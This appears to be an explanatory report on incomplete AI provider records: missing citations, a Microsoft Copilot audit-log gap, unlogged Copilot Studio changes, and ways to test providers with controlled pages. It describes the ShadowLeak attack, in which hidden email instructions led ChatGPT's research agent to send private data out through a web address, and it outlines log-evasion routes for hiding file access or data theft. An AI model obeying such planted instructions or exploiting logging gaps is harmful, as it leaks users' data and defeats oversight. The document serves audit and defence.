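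Newer measurements of other systems still show a gap between the sources a system lists and those it cites. In September 2026, *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) ran 50 test cases on Perplexity's Sonar, 15 times each. Over the 15 runs, the API listed a median of 21 different websites per case, but the answers' numbered citations pointed to a median of 13. These are totals over repeated runs, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2025.

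The record can also depend on whether a question goes through the API or the consumer product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same 1,140 mental health prompts to both versions of three companies' systems. The products returned 15,942 citations and the APIs returned 10,718, so an investigator who repeats a user's question through the API should expect different sources from the ones the user saw.

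In the same study, only 50.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's 380 API responses showed evidence of a search. The rest contained neither a search entry nor a citation, and the study concludes that the model had decided not to search. This is probably correct, since the newer interface normally reports searches, but it depends on OpenAI's record being complete.

### File access missing from Microsoft's audit log

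A provider's records may omit search sources, which makes an answer harder to check, or audit log entries, which can hide who read a confidential file. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents on its employees' behalf. It runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company relies on Microsoft's audit log to find out which files Copilot opened.

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that this log could omit files Copilot had accessed. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when an employee asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had accessed the file for that employee. If the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still provided the summary, but the log stayed empty.

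An employee planning to leave for a competitor could have used this to read files without leaving a record. Log entries could also go missing by accident. Korman found the problem while testing a product feature that depended on the log, when he noticed that entries were sometimes missing.

Copilot's software may have written the log entry when it added the link to its answer, rather than when it opened the file, which would explain why an answer without a link left no entry. This is a guess, since nothing Korman quotes from Microsoft explains the cause. If so, the fault resembles the GPT-4o case, where the record seems to have covered only the pages shown to the user, not everything the system retrieved.

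Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on July 4. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. On August 2, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18. Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important", one level below "critical".

Microsoft did not issue a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. It told Korman that it issues them only when customers have to take action, and it could install this fix itself. On August 14, it also told him it had no plans to notify customers.

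Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for installing a fix, because customers didn't need to do anything to get correct entries after August 17. But they needed to know that earlier entries might be missing. For instance, a hospital investigating who had read a patient's file in June 2025 could have searched the log, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that nobody had used Copilot to read it.

Nearly all of this comes from Korman, whose company, Pistachio, sells security products. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* repeats the main facts but lists his post as its only report, so it does not confirm them independently. Bargury's earlier discovery does support the central claim. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries.

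### Administrative changes in Copilot Studio

Another gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrative activity in the product is logged by default. To check this, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours for the events to appear in the log, and compared the entries with Microsoft's list of events (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026).

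Four kinds of change had left no entry:

- Changing how users of the agent have to log in.
- Changing the settings of App Insights, a service that can record the agent's conversations.
- Sharing the agent with other people in the company.
- Publishing a new version of the agent.

Together, these gaps could have hidden an entire data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation recording, published the agent, and then questioned it anonymously from outside the company. Microsoft's log of Copilot conversations would not have recorded the exchange, because it only covers logged-in users. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out.

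Microsoft fixed the logging by October 5, 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November, Datadog retested and found two of them, the changes to login and to App Insights, missing again. Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming. By January, one of the two events appeared some of the time.

On March 2, 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog reported on March 10 that the two events were still not appearing consistently, and the report gives no later status. Companies that use Copilot Studio should therefore test both events themselves before relying on the log.

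### ShadowLeak

Some activity never touches the customer's systems. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that the security company demonstrated against Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks and can read a user's email if the user connects a mailbox.

The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden from the human reader. When the user later asked ChatGPT to research the inbox, the agent read the hidden instructions, collected private details from other emails, and sent them to the attacker as part of a web address. The user didn't have to click anything. In Radware's tests, a simple version of the attack worked about half the time.

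According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, OpenAI learned of the problem on June 18, 2025, and fixed it in early August. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek reports any real victims.

The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so the data never passed through the customer's network or the ChatGPT software on the user's computer. As with other provider-hosted tools, a log of the customer's network would have shown only traffic to OpenAI, and Radware says the request left no forensic evidence at the customer's boundary. The customer still had the attacker's email, unless someone had deleted it, but it was evidence only of an attempt to steal data.

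OpenAI was in a much better position because its software had to construct the full web address, including the stolen details, to request it. OpenAI could have logged that address with the time, the user's account and the emails the agent had just read. An investigator could have used that entry to determine which details left and where they went. Neither report says whether OpenAI kept such an entry. Radware calls the actions "unlogged", but it could observe only the customer's side.

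Radware recommends logging every action an agent takes, along with who requested it and why. In this case, only OpenAI could have kept that log, and the customer could only have asked OpenAI to share the entries. A similar page request should be easier to find in today's Responses interface, because the entry for an opened page includes its address.

### Three kinds of incomplete record

A customer who finds no entry for an event should consider three explanations:

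| Kind of record | What exists | What the customer can do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never made | No entry anywhere | Nothing for past events; ask for better logging in future | Copilot opening a file without adding a link |
| Made but withheld | An entry that only the provider can read | Ask for it, or rely on a contract or a legal right to it | The web request in ShadowLeak, if OpenAI logged it |
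| Disclosed in part | Some details in the response, with others left out | Change the request settings or use another interface | Search citations without the other pages consulted |

The examples are only possible ones because the customer often can't tell the explanations apart. Microsoft's audit log had no entry for the file, but the underlying storage system may have kept its own record of the access. In that case, Microsoft could still have told the hospital who read the patient's file. If no such record existed, nobody could have recovered the information, even with a court order.

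Partial disclosure is the easiest of the three to miss because the customer's record looks complete. An empty log for a day when employees used Copilot would look odd, but a trace with two cited pages doesn't show that the model also retrieved ten others.

### Testing a provider with controlled pages

An independent test needs an event that the tester can observe without the provider's help. For web tools, the tester can publish pages on a server it controls, ask a model about them, and compare the server's log with the provider's record. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, did much of this between September and November 2026, at a cost of about $400 in API fees. Their method works like this:

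1. Create a new page containing a secret code that nobody could guess.
2. Add a unique tag to the page's address, so that any request for that address can only have come from this test.
3. Give a model the address and ask for the code.
4. Check the server's log for a request, the answer for the code, and the API's response for any report of the fetch.

The tag is necessary because a web server can't always identify its visitors. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sent a median of six requests per question under the names of ordinary browsers, from 7,774 different addresses. Without the tag, the requests would have looked like thousands of separate visitors.

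The code is necessary because a request doesn't prove that the model read the page. OpenAI's software downloaded Markdown files but then rejected them as unsupported. In other tests, Chen and colleagues changed a page and asked about it again. Even when OpenAI fetched the new version while answering, about 60% of its answers still quoted the old one.

A model can also read a page without any new request to the server. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered one customer's question from a copy of the page fetched for another customer. A tester who looked only at the server's log would miss these uses.

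The providers' own reports varied a great deal in quality. Chen and colleagues used public web pages that display a steadily rising number to check the retrieval times that Anthropic's fetch tool returns, and found them accurate to within about a minute. On 90 busy homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on a copy more than an hour old, which a developer can detect by storing the retrieval times. OpenAI, xAI and Google returned no retrieval times in the study.

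Google's page-reading tool sometimes reported an error after successfully downloading a page. In nine calls with one Gemini model, it downloaded the whole test page but returned the status "ERROR", and the model said that it couldn't access the page. A trace of those calls would wrongly indicate that Google never received the page. The tool also reported errors for a well-known public page, so this was probably a fault and not an attempt to hide anything.

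Citations were no better as evidence that the model had read a page. On the public homepages, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% of answers in which the model wrote that it couldn't read the page.

### What the comparison can show

The same method could check whether OpenAI's list of sources is complete. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, because they used OpenAI's models through a gateway that returned only a citation. A tester would need to call OpenAI directly, request the full list, and use a set of linked pages so that the model opens some that it doesn't cite. Each page would have one of four results:

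| Request in the server's log | Address in the provider's list | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The provider recorded the fetch and disclosed it |
| Yes | No | The provider never recorded the fetch, or left it out of the response |
| No | Yes | The provider used a stored copy, or listed a search result that nobody opened |
| No | No | The model didn't use the page, unless its code appears in the answer |

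The second row matters most. If the tester collected 300 separate fetches and all of them appeared in OpenAI's list, the true share of missing fetches would very likely be below 1%. If 30 were missing, the list would clearly be incomplete.

The comparison would still not show why a fetch was missing. The tester could first look for it in the provider's dashboard and consumer product, which sometimes show more than the API. If it isn't there, the tester could send the provider the tagged address and the exact time, and ask for its internal record. If the provider produces the record, the API omitted it. Otherwise, the provider may never have made one, may have deleted it, or may not want to share it, and only an auditor with access to the provider's systems could determine which.

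A company could run a similar test based on ShadowLeak. It could connect a mailbox containing only invented emails, ask the agent to open a tagged page on the company's own server, and look for the page's address in every record OpenAI offers its customers. If the address is missing, the company knows it would have trouble investigating a real leak.

A tester can check an audit log by using known actions instead of pages, as Datadog did. A company with Microsoft 365 Copilot could ask it to summarise a marked test file in ten different ways, with and without a link, and check that the log contains ten entries. This takes perhaps an hour of work and a day of waiting.

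Such tests need repeating because providers change their systems without notice. In October 2026, partway through Chen and colleagues' study, Anthropic's fetch tool began to make new requests for test pages that forbid stored copies. Until then, it had ignored that instruction. Datadog found the second failure in Copilot Studio only because it reran its test after Microsoft had fixed the first.
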